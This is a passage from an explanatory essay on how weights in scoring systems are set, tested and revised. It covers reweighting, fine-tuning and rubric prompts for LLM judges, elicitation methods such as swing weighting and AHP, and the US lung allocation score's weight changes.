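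Some flips are predictable. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) treats the similarly accurate models that multiplicity allows as candidates for the next update, and uses their disagreements to estimate how many predictions the update will change. The claim checker's owner could train ten versions of the reliability model with different random seeds and send any claim on which they disagree to an editor, so that the claim's verdict doesn't depend on the seed.

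Tests on stored cases can't show how a system will behave with new ones, so developers also release updates in stages. At first the new version runs alongside the old one and its verdicts have no effect. It then decides a small share of real cases, and finally all of them if nothing has gone wrong. Developers can go back to the old model if they keep it and its training data. Amsterdam followed most of this sequence. Its reweighted model looked fair while its verdicts had no effect, but it failed in the next stage, when it had processed fewer than 1,600 applications. The project's manager wanted about another 12 months to refine it, but the city official in charge of social affairs decided to stop.

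## With a language model as judge, is it better to reweight, retrain or rewrite the instructions?

The owner of a large language model judge can change its verdicts by rewriting the instructions in its prompt, without editing a constant or training anything. She can also retrain the model by fine-tuning it on examples of correct verdicts, or she can have it compare answers on separate criteria and then fit weights to combine the results. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on the same data.

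### Where the judges disagree

Cao and colleagues first asked why language models so often prefer different answers to the same question. Two models may rate the answers' qualities differently, or they may agree on the ratings but weight the qualities differently.

The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public data sets and gave them to 21 models with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Each model chose the better answer in every pair. It also stated which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and warmth. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers asked every attribute question twice, with the answers swapped, and kept a result only if the model picked the same answer both times. They left the two smallest models out of the main analysis of agreement because both chose the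 second answer about 80 per cent of the time.

When two of the remaining 19 judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, and they still agreed on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred answer A and 11 preferred answer B, yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply found A more insightful. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 disputed pairs, agreeing 57.6 per cent of the time about the winner and 92.8 per cent of the time about the attributes.

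The 85.9 per cent figure depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. Where two judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent reply in only 22 per cent of the attribute comparisons. When the researchers used replies from only one presentation order, agreement was 69.5 per cent. When they treated "no clear answer" as a third reply and corrected for chance, the judges agreed slightly less about attributes than about winners. So two judges seldom contradict each other when both reply consistently, but often at least one of them gives an inconsistent reply.

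The average also hides disagreement about some of the most important attributes. With all 21 judges included, those that chose different winners agreed on final-answer correctness in only 66.0 per cent of comparisons and on factual accuracy in 64.2 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent. They agreed on harmfulness in 91.5 per cent. If two judges disagree about which answer is correct, changing the weight given to correctness won't resolve that disagreement.

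### Estimating a judge's weights

To find out how much each attribute counts for a judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent reply. The constant b is the judge's general leaning towards A.

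Suppose two judges both find A more correct and B more concise. The first has weights of 1.2 for correctness and 0.8 for conciseness. With b at 0, its sum is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it prefers A with a probability of 0.60. The second has weights of 0.7 and 1.3, so its sum is −0.6, its probability of preferring A is 0.35, and it chooses B instead.

Such a formula predicted about 82 per cent of the judges' choices. When the researchers fitted each judge's weights separately on two parts of the data, the two sets were nearly identical, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Between judges, the weights correlated at only 0.61 on average, and at 0.58 when the researchers fitted every judge's choices to the same attribute comparisons. The weights describe how the judges behave, but a language model may not add up 87 numbers internally.

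### Refitting the weights or fine-tuning the model

The same formula can adapt a judge to someone else's standard. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each data set. They used three quarters of the pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. The labels came from people in nine data sets, from other models in two, and from benchmark designers in six. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved.

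Part of that gain came from one unusual data set, RM-Bench, from which the researchers used only pairs with a plain correct answer and a longer, more elaborately formatted wrong one. Weights that favour the plainer answer get nearly all of these pairs right, and average agreement rose from 65 to 94 per cent. Without RM-Bench, the average gain across the other data sets was 3.99 percentage points.

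Refitting lowered the judges' scores on JudgeBench by 2.35 points on average. Kimi-K3, the largest model, fell from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent. Some JudgeBench comparisons depend on which answer is correct, and a strong model can often work that out. Replacing its verdict with a sum of 87 comparisons probably discards some of that reasoning. The fit also had only 463 training pairs, far fewer than the 15 or 20 per criterion that Dawes thought necessary.

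The researchers then fine-tuned four of the judges on the same labels. The table shows each judge's percentage agreement with the reference labels after training on 256 labels from each data set and after training on all the labels, about 2,070 per data set on average.

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 | Reweighted, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | Reweighted, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 65.70 | 67.78 | 72.94 | 69.49 |
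| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 66.43 | 70.80 | 73.50 | 71.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 70.96 | 72.46 | 75.65 | 74.29 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 64.81 | 70.16 | 68.48 | 72.04 |

With 256 labels per data set, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning left two of them worse than before. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. Cao and colleagues write in their abstract that reweighting outperforms fine-tuning, and do not mention that the result reverses with more labels. An owner with a few hundred labels should probably reweight, while one with thousands should try both. The experiment doesn't show how many labels fine-tuning needs to overtake reweighting, because the researchers did not fine-tune with any number of labels in between, and they ran each fine-tuning only once.

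Their explanation is that a label shows which answer to prefer but not why. Fine-tuning has to learn from the labels both what to look for and how much weight to give it, whereas reweighting has to learn only the weights. With enough labels, fine-tuning can also learn patterns that a weighted sum can't represent, such as a preference for brevity that depends on the question.

Reweighting takes more computation each time the judge is used. With 87 attributes and two presentation orders, the model must answer 174 questions about every pair, while a fine-tuned judge can give its verdict in a single reply. The owner can reduce this to 12 questions per pair by keeping only the six attributes with the largest weights, which preserved between 70 and 87 per cent of the gain on the four judges in the table.

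### Fitted weights are still fitted

The weights that produced these gains all came from a regression. Each judge has 87 weights for each of 17 data sets, or 1,479 in total. The experiment therefore supports refitting over fine-tuning when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that an owner would do well by choosing the weights herself.

Better agreement with the labels also doesn't show that the labels are worth following. Longer answers tended to win in Nectar, where a language model produced the labels, while shorter ones tended to win in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark. Weights fitted to Nectar therefore make the judge favor longer answers, and weights fitted to PPE Best-of-K make it penalize them. Both count as improvements if success means agreement with the labels.

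Readable weights make this easier to notice. An owner who finds a large positive weight on verbosity can set it to zero, which she couldn't do inside a fine-tuned model. But the attributes also include elaboration, detail level and information density, which probably correlate with length. If she removes the verbosity weight and refits the rest, the weights on those attributes may change so that the judge still favours longer answers.

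### Rewriting the instructions

For the third method, Cao and colleagues listed the six attributes with the largest fitted weights for each judge and data set as a rubric in the prompt. The judge determined how much each criterion counted. The table compares the results with reweighting on the same six attributes. The last two columns give the similarity between the judge's own weights and the weights fitted to the reference labels, where 100 is a perfect match.

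| Judge | Agreement, no rubric | Agreement, rubric | Agreement, six attributes reweighted | Similarity, no rubric | Similarity, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 66.83 | 68.58 | 58.89 | 54.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 68.14 | 70.94 | 60.46 | 74.26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 73.33 | 73.26 | 51.21 | 71.53 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 68.07 | 70.69 | 69.89 | 71.87 |

The rubric improved all four judges, and on Qwen3.5-27B it did as well as reweighting. But its effect on the weights was unpredictable. It moved them a long way towards the target for two judges, hardly at all for Llama-4-Scout, and slightly away from it for Qwen3.5-4B, whose verdicts improved anyway. With the rubric, the original attribute comparisons predicted every judge's verdicts about 3 points less well than before, so the new instructions had changed something other than the weights.

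An owner can write "correctness counts for half" in a prompt, but the model may not apply that weight. To find out what weight the model gives correctness, she would have to collect verdicts and fit the weights, as the researchers did.

The wording of each criterion is also hard to control. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write criteria that would distinguish good answers from bad ones and get consistent replies from different judges. Asking for these properties raised accuracy from 48.07 to 48.44 per cent. Testing candidate criteria on six sample answers and keeping those that worked best raised it to 49.00 per cent, but nearly 18 per cent of the revisions selected failed a check on their meaning. Discarding revisions that failed this check before the test gave 49.93 per cent. All four figures are close to what guessing would achieve, so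 the experiment is more useful as a guide to testing rubrics than as evidence of how good these rubrics were.

Qian and colleagues also measured how well judges apply a criterion once it is written. They edited correct answers so that each violated known criteria, then asked two models to find the violations. When the models judged each criterion separately, they identified exactly the violated criteria in only 12 to 41 per cent of cases. Telling the model which broader heading a criterion belonged to raised this in every test, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. This change to the instructions is useful and easy to make, but most of the mistakes remained.

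### Do weights in a rubric help?

Other systems use a rubric, as Fan and colleagues did, with a program that adds up the judge's replies on the separate criteria. The designer can then give each criterion a weight. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether weighting the criteria is worthwhile.

Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and the judge's replies the same and changed only how the program combined them. They started with a flat list of criteria whose importance a model had rated from 1 to 5. They then tried combining scores level by level through a hierarchy, lowering the weight of overlapping criteria, and doing both. Compared with the flat list, accuracy changed by between −1.67 and +0.27 points, depending on the method and the judge. The researchers conclude that the choice of method adds little. But the flat list already had importance weights, so the experiment does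 not compare weighted criteria with equally weighted ones.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Not All Criteria Matter*. They showed a model two criteria at a time, in both orders, and asked which was more important, rather than asking it for numbers. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. For example, if the multiple is 2 and the model judges accuracy more important than either tone or formatting, and those two equally important, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the model's replies are circular, with each criterion beating the next and the last beating the first, no weights can match them all. The program then shows the model its earlier replies, asks again, and keeps the new replies only if they are more consistent.

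The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the total favoured the answer that the benchmark's labels preferred.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model assigns numbers | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
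| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

The largest reported improvement, "up to 5.79%", is a relative gain. It is the rise from 72.0 to 76.2 per cent in the last row, or about 4.2 points. The other gains are between 1.3 and 2.9 points. Yang and colleagues also chose the multiple and the required consistency separately for each benchmark, so the method may perform somewhat worse on new data.

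The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When a model assigned the weights directly, as in the flat list that Qian and colleagues started from, they never beat equal weights by as much as a point on any benchmark in the table, and did worse on two. The method that lowers the weight of overlapping criteria beat these model-assigned weights by only 0.2 points on RubricBench, which supplied part of the data for the other study, but by 2.1 points on Precise-IF. Someone who tested only on RubricBench could easily conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

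Besides importance, a weight can measure how certain the judge's reply is, as in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The judge answers six wordings of each question, and the majority decides. The program compares the split with about 2,000 earlier votes for which the correct answer is known. If five of the six replies are "yes", the vote is one sixth away from a unanimous "yes". If 599 of 2,000 earlier votes were at least that far from the correct answer, the weight is (1 + 599)/(2,000 + 1), or about 0.30. A unanimous vote gets a weight of 1. The program then scales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each answer.

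The main comparison covered three judges and five benchmarks. The largest gain was on Precise-IF with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, where the method raised accuracy from 62.5 to 75.9 per cent. The smallest was on RubricBench with GLM 5.3, from 80.3 to 81.8 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the majority vote, which changed the criterion scores. In the Precise-IF example, voting with equal weights reached 68.2 per cent. The method does not protect against confident mistakes, since a unanimous wrong vote gets the full weight.

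These weights serve a different purpose from the claim checker's constants. They vary from one answer to the next, so nobody can set them in advance. An owner therefore cannot use them to make accuracy count for more than tone. They are consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that a criterion the judge assesses poorly should not gain influence. A designer could multiply an importance weight by a certainty weight, although none of the three studies tested this.

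The choice of criteria can matter far more than any of these schemes. Pan and colleagues tested both human-checked and model-written criteria on RubricBench. With equal weights, accuracy was 78 to 80 per cent with the human-checked criteria and 50 to 56 per cent with the model-written ones. Certainty weights never added more than about 3 points to either. On ResearchQA the gap between the two sets was smaller, at 3 to 8 points.

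### Refitting on the judge's written reasons

*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the model unchanged, but works from its explanation instead of a list of attributes. The judge writes its reasons and gives a score. A program turns the reasons into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A regression fitted to human ratings then predicts a better score from the embedding and the original score. The regression could reproduce the old judge by giving the original score a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so in principle the fitting should do no harm.

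They tested the idea with two small judges, Prometheus and Llama, on two data sets of paired answers. In Offset Bias, the worse answer reads well but contains a serious flaw. In Nectar, GPT-4 ranked the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the original judge and the regression, using the best version of each in every row.

| Data set and judge | Labels used | Original | Regression | Fine-tuned |
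|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset Bias, Prometheus | 680 | 64.8 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Offset Bias, Llama | 680 | 61.5 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| Nectar, Prometheus | 8,390 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Nectar, Llama | 8,390 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 77.0 |

With 680 labels, the regression roughly matched fine-tuning on one judge and did better on the other. With 8,390 labels, fine-tuning did better on both. The data sets differ in other ways, but this is the pattern Cao and colleagues found. In the last row, the regression did slightly worse than the original judge, so the protection against harm doesn't always work in practice.

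On data sets of single ratings, the regression mostly corrected the scale. On one collection of summaries, it cut Prometheus's average squared error from 6.35 to 2.63. But it ranked the summaries no better overall, and it did clearly worse on one of three measures of rank and correlation.

Training took at most about a tenth of the time that fine-tuning needed. The result is a set of constants that can be stored and reapplied but not interpreted. Fixed weights are only as informative as the criteria they multiply, and none of the thousands of entries in an embedding stands for accuracy or tone, so an owner who wants accuracy to count for more has no number to edit.

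### The best case for retraining

Fine-tuning should help most when the judge's basic assessments are wrong, as in conceptual reasoning, which covers arguments in fields like philosophy or AI safety strategy where nobody can check an answer against a known result. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the LMCA data set contains 560 position statements, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, including strength, correctness and an "overall" rating.

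*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B to predict these ratings. The model replies with a digit from 0 to 9, and a program averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the rating is 6.7. During training, digits close to the expert's rating earned partial credit because the experts' ratings are uncertain.

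The team split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the fine-tuned judge ranked unseen critiques better than the original judge in all five. On average, it closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Most of the improvement came from critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless. In one test set, the original judge gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 per cent of these critiques written by models and 10 per cent of those written by people. The fine-tuned judge scored none of them that high.

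That pattern could mean the judge had only learned to discount critiques written in a certain style, so the team tested it on reworded versions. It still outperformed the original judge. This rules out simple memorising of phrases, though the team acknowledges that the judge may rely on other superficial cues that survive rewording. In Mandarin translation, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the original in two of the five tests, possibly because training stopped too early. In one of the five divisions, training for four times as long cut the ranking error from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin, compared with about 0.1 before any fine-tuning.

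If a model gives fluent nonsense nearly full marks, its criterion scores are wrong, and giving "overall quality" a different weight won't fix them. The team didn't test reweighting, though. The experts' ratings on seven dimensions would allow a direct comparison, in which the unchanged model scores the six dimensions other than overall quality and a regression combines those scores. Each training set has only about 340 critiques, and the results of Cao and colleagues give some reason to expect that reweighting would also do well with so few, provided the model can assess the separate dimensions.

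### When the judge model is replaced

Switching to a new language model changes the criterion scores, even when the fixed weights that multiply them stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested the effect by changing the judge while GPT-4.1 continued to supply the importance weights for the same criteria. The table gives percentage accuracy on Precise-IF.

| Judge | Equal weights | Importance weights |
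|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 72.8 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.4 | 76.9 |

Replacing GLM-5.1 with GPT-4.1-mini would lose 11.4 points, nearly three times the largest gain from the weights with any judge in the table. Gemini-3.5-Flash and GLM-5.1 differ by only 0.2 points, but they could still disagree on up to 46 per cent of the pairs, the sum of their error rates.

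If the judge gives an overall verdict, upgrading the model may also change the judge's priorities without anyone choosing the new ones. Cao and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gives following instructions more weight than correctness.

Such a change may not show in the documentation. Suppose a language model supplies the claim checker's reliability scores, which have ranged from 2 to 10. A new model replaces it and scores the same sources from 4 to 8. The file still lists weights of 0.5 for reliability and 0.3 for directness, but differences in reliability scores are now half as large. Reliability therefore has as much influence as a weight of 0.25 would have given it before, which is less than directness has. Someone reading the file would conclude that reliability still counts most.

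The other methods have the same difficulty. A prompt works with any model, but a new model may interpret it differently. Fine-tuning changes the parameters of one model, so the owner has to repeat it for the next. The certainty weights of Pan and colleagues come with a mathematical guarantee that a correct vote will rarely get a low weight, but the guarantee holds only for the same judge and the same six wordings. Whichever method the owner uses, only the labelled cases carry over.

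Version pinning delays the problem. The owner requests an exact, dated version of the model instead of a general name that the provider may later attach to a newer one, and she records that version beside the weights. She should also record the full prompt, the settings and the order in which the model sees the answers, because small differences can matter. Cao and colleagues found that one of their 21 judges had received an extra default instruction, which may explain some of its unusual verdicts. If the model runs on a provider's servers, pinning works only until the provider retires that version. An owner who runs a model with downloadable parameters can keep her own copy.

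Before switching models, she can re-score a reference set. For the claim checker, this might be 300 claims stored with the old model's criterion scores and the verdicts of human fact-checkers. She runs the new model on them and compares the results for each criterion separately, because opposite changes in two criteria can leave the average total unchanged. She should also run the old model again to see how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

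Her next step depends on how the scores differ. If every reliability score is a point higher, she can subtract the point. If the scores have shrunk to a range of 4 to 8, she can double each score's distance from 6, which turns 4 back into 2 and 8 back into 10. Both corrections restore the meaning of the documented weight, and she can record them next to it. If the new model ranks the sources differently, no rescaling will help. She then has to read the claims on which the models differ and decide which model is right, and she may have to refit the weights or keep the old model.

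A set of 300 claims has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1 claim in 100. One example is easy to overlook, so she may want to add more claims of the kinds where a mistake would do the most harm. Pan and colleagues recommend recalibrating their weights from time to time even if the judge stays the same, because the answers it assesses will change.

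## How can weights be set and revised by a documented procedure?

Correcting a new judge's scores preserves the meaning of the old weights, but it doesn't help an owner choose her first weights or revise them when she changes her mind. Most people can say that one criterion matters more than another but struggle to say by how much. Researchers have developed methods of questioning that turn such opinions into numbers. If the owner keeps the questions and answers, others can see where each weight came from, and she can ask the same questions again later.

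### Three ways to ask

In swing weighting, the owner of the claim checker imagines a claim that scores 0 on reliability, directness and corroboration, and decides which score she would most like to raise to 10. If she picks reliability, she gives that swing 100 points and rates the other two against it, say 60 for directness and 40 for corroboration. Dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

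The method assumes that a swing is worth the same whatever the other scores are. It also works badly if the person setting the weights ignores the range of each scale. If she redefines the reliability scale to run from the old score of 4 to the old score of 9, the swing covers half the old distance and should get about 50 points. People tend to lower the points too little because they are still thinking about how important reliability is in general.

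In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person compares two criteria at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose the owner says that reliability is twice as important as directness, directness is three times as important as corroboration, and reliability is five times as important as corroboration. Her answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that reliability is six times as important as corroboration. The weights that best fit her answers are about 0.58 for reliability, 0.31 for directness and 0.11 for corroboration.

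A consistency ratio measures the contradiction. For three criteria, let q be the last comparison divided by the product of the first two, here 5/6. Then:

λ = 1 + q^(1/3) + q^(−1/3)

consistency ratio = (λ − 3) / (2 × 0.58)

If the answers are perfectly consistent, λ is 3 and the ratio is 0. The 0.58 is the average of (λ − 3)/2 for answers picked at random. By convention, anyone whose ratio exceeds 0.1 should reconsider their answers, but the owner's ratio is only 0.003.

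Suppose she says instead that reliability is twice as important as directness, directness twice as important as corroboration, and corroboration twice as important as reliability. Then q is 1/8, λ is 3.5 and the consistency ratio is 0.43. The best-fitting weights are a third each, so without the ratio, a reader would wrongly think she had judged the criteria equally important. But a low ratio shows only that her answers are consistent with each other. AHP also has the same difficulty with ranges if its questions don't mention them.

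A choice survey asks people to choose between whole cases. For example, editors might compare two claims with equally direct evidence. Claim A scores 8 for reliability and 3 for corroboration, while claim B scores 6 for reliability and has a corroboration score that varies between questions. If the editors split evenly when B's corroboration is 8, they are treating two points of reliability as worth five of corroboration, which is the same trade-off as in the current weights. With more criteria, a regression estimates all the weights at once, as Cao and colleagues did with language models' choices. This method assumes that respondents consider everything they are shown, but tired respondents may look at only one criterion. If the editors belong to two camps with opposite priorities, the average weights may describe neither camp.

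### Public choices about kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors so that each gets a suitable kidney. An algorithm decides who swaps with whom. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that committees often set the weights in such algorithms ad hoc. The researchers tried to get the weights from the public instead.

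They first asked 100 people which characteristics of a patient ought to count. Age, health-related behaviour and general health came up most often. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles, which gave 8,092 choices.

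The researchers converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each profile has a score p and:

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If people choose one patient over another 80 per cent of the time, the first patient's score is four times the second's. The last column of the table shows alternative weights that the researchers tried later.

| Patient | Bradley-Terry score | Alternative weight |
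|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinker, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rare drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another. Freedman and colleagues warn that the first patient's score doesn't make saving her more than four times as important as saving the second. If every respondent thought one patient very slightly more deserving, they would all choose her, and the ratio between the two scores would grow without limit.

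In simulations of five years of matching, the researchers used the weights only to choose among solutions with the maximum number of transplants. An algorithm without the weights matched about 62 per cent of patients whatever their profile. With the Bradley-Terry scores, it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The change mostly affected patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB. The alternative weights, which keep the order but make the gaps tiny and equal, gave almost the same results.

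The size of such weights can still matter. With the Bradley-Terry scores, one patient with the top profile outweighs one of each of the other seven together, since their scores add up to only 0.48. With the alternative weights, any two patients outweigh any one. The two sets would lead to very different decisions if an algorithm could use them to accept fewer transplants. Freedman and colleagues ruled out that use because no respondent had compared different numbers of patients. They also don't recommend their weights for a real exchange, where doctors, patients and donors should have a say.

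### Experts and survey respondents

In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two sources of weights on 10,000 website privacy policies. A language model extracted the practices each policy describes. A program then scored the policy on how well it protects users and how far it serves the company's business interests, using a weight between 0 and 1 for each practice. For example, detailed privacy settings can receive a higher weight than requiring users to opt out by post.

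The researchers chose one set of weights themselves. For the other, they asked 50 people with expertise in security, privacy, privacy law or data science to rate each practice from 1 to 5, and averaged the answers. The two sets ranked the policies almost identically, with rank correlations of 98.1 per cent for business interests and 99.4 per cent for user protection. Because the respondents were all experts, this is little evidence of whether the public would agree with the researchers. As with Dawes's formulas, two sets of weights can also correlate highly across thousands of policies but disagree about particular ones.

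A third score, for transparency, gives a statement 0.2 if it applies to all data, 0.5 if it applies to some data but doesn't identify which, and 1 if it is specific. The respondents compared 13 pairs of statements and had a clear preference in nine, eight of which matched the researchers' order. The exception was a choice between a statement about all data and one about some unidentified data. So the survey supports most of the order, but it doesn't establish that 0.2 and 0.5 are the right values, or even that a statement about some unidentified data should score higher than one about all data.

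### The US lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, has published the constants it uses for lungs and much of the debate about them. Its earlier rules sorted candidates into 36 classes, largely by distance, so somebody 249 nautical miles from the donor could come before a far sicker person at 251. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, report that when researchers translated the old rules for adult donors into a weighted sum, proximity had 81 per cent of the weight and medical priority had 10 per cent.

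In an AHP exercise, 196 participants, including patients and transplant professionals, generally ranked children, survival and hard-to-match candidates above efficient placement of the organs. OPTN's lung committee also did the exercise. Before repeating it, the members met to discuss exchange rates and pairwise comparisons, according to a meeting summary by OPTN (2020). The first column of figures below shows the committee's rounded answers from OPTN (2021). The second shows the weights that took effect in March 2023, and the third shows those the board approved in November 2025.

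| Goal | Committee's AHP answers | March 2023 | Approved November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list (urgency) | 29 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 13 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 17 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 | 31 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Earlier living donor | 4 | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 per cent on each attribute, and the system multiplies that rating by the attribute's weight. The urgency scale is curved, so a candidate expected to live half of the coming year without a transplant gets about 4.2 points, only a sixth of the maximum. The committee reasoned that losing a day removes a quarter of the remaining chance for someone with four days left, but only 1 per cent for someone with 100 days.

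The committee did not simply adopt its AHP answers. It had ten sets of weights simulated in two rounds and used an analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to see how much a change in one weight would cost the other goals. That analysis found, for example, no further benefit for children from a weight above 30 per cent. These are some of the results from the second round:

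| Policy | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 |
| Weights later adopted | 260 | 23.44% | 353 |
| Efficiency raised to 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 |
| Urgency worth twice survival after transplant | 231 | 23.71% | 345 |

All six sets of weights in that round cut deaths on the waiting list by at least a third, so replacing the old classes mattered more than the exact weights. But the committee did not pick the set with the fewest waiting-list deaths. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after transplant would have prevented another 29 of these deaths in the simulation, with slightly more deaths after transplant, and no simulation can determine how to balance the two.

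### A weight of 5 that was worth half a point

Candidates with blood type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to candidates of any blood type. The old rules usually offered lungs first to candidates with the donor's own blood type. The new score dropped this preference and gave blood type a weight of 5. In the first three months, transplants for type O candidates fell from 308 to 276, while they rose for every other blood type. Type O candidates made up about half of the waiting list but received only 35.4 per cent of the transplants, down from 45.8 per cent.

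*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) explains that the simulations let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so every set of weights the committee considered wrongly seemed to help type O candidates. Comparing more sets would not have exposed the error, because every comparison relied on the same simulation. The mistake also casts some doubt on the other forecasts.

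The published constants did contain a warning. A candidate's blood type rating depended on the share of donors who were incompatible with her, and rose steeply as that share approached 100 per cent. For type O the share was about half, so the rating was:

(100^0.5 − 1) / 99 = 0.091

Multiplying that by 5 gives 0.455 points, the most any blood type earned. Under OPTN's urgency formula, a candidate expected to live half of the coming year would gain the same number of points if their life expectancy fell by about ten days.

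The committee changed the scale rather than the weight. On the old scale, giving type O candidates 5 points would have taken a weight of about 55. The largest weight that its analysts tried was 20, which would have given them 1.8. The committee divided each blood type's share of incompatible donors by the share for type O, which put type O at the top of the scale, and made the curve less steep. Type O candidates now got 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The weight in the published table was still 5, although type O candidates now got eleven times as many points from it.

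OPTN shortened the public comment period to two weeks. Support averaged 4.7 out of 5, although OPTN (2023) recorded concerns that type O would now get too many points. The board approved the change on 22 September, and OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) gives 27 September as the expected start date, less than seven months after the score launched.

In the first six months, lung-alone transplants rose by 11.2 per cent, from 1,387 to 1,543 (OPTN, 2023). This overall figure would have hidden the problem, a fall in transplants for type O recipients from 646 to 601 over the same period, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy*.

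OPTN (2024) found that after a full year the transplant rate had risen by 16 per cent and that deaths on the waiting list, including removals of people who had become too sick, had fallen from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. That year covers both blood type scales, and comparing two years can't separate the score's effect from other changes. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* confirms that transplant rates for type O candidates rose after the amendment.

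### A second change to the weights

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency responsible for OPTN, documented a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence, meaning that staff had bypassed the official ranking. The next month, OPTN's board voted to reduce travel so that the ranking would be easier to follow. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that the weight on placement efficiency, which reflects travel distance, rose from 10 to 15 per cent, and every other weight fell to 85/90 of its old value. The relative weights of, say, urgency and blood type therefore stayed the same.

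The board also replaced the scale for distance, which made more difference than the change in weight. Under OPTN's old formulas, a candidate at a hospital 400 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points more than an otherwise identical candidate 1,000 nautical miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points, more than a third of the maximum for urgency. Over this range, distance now counts for about seven times as much as before, although its weight rose by only half.

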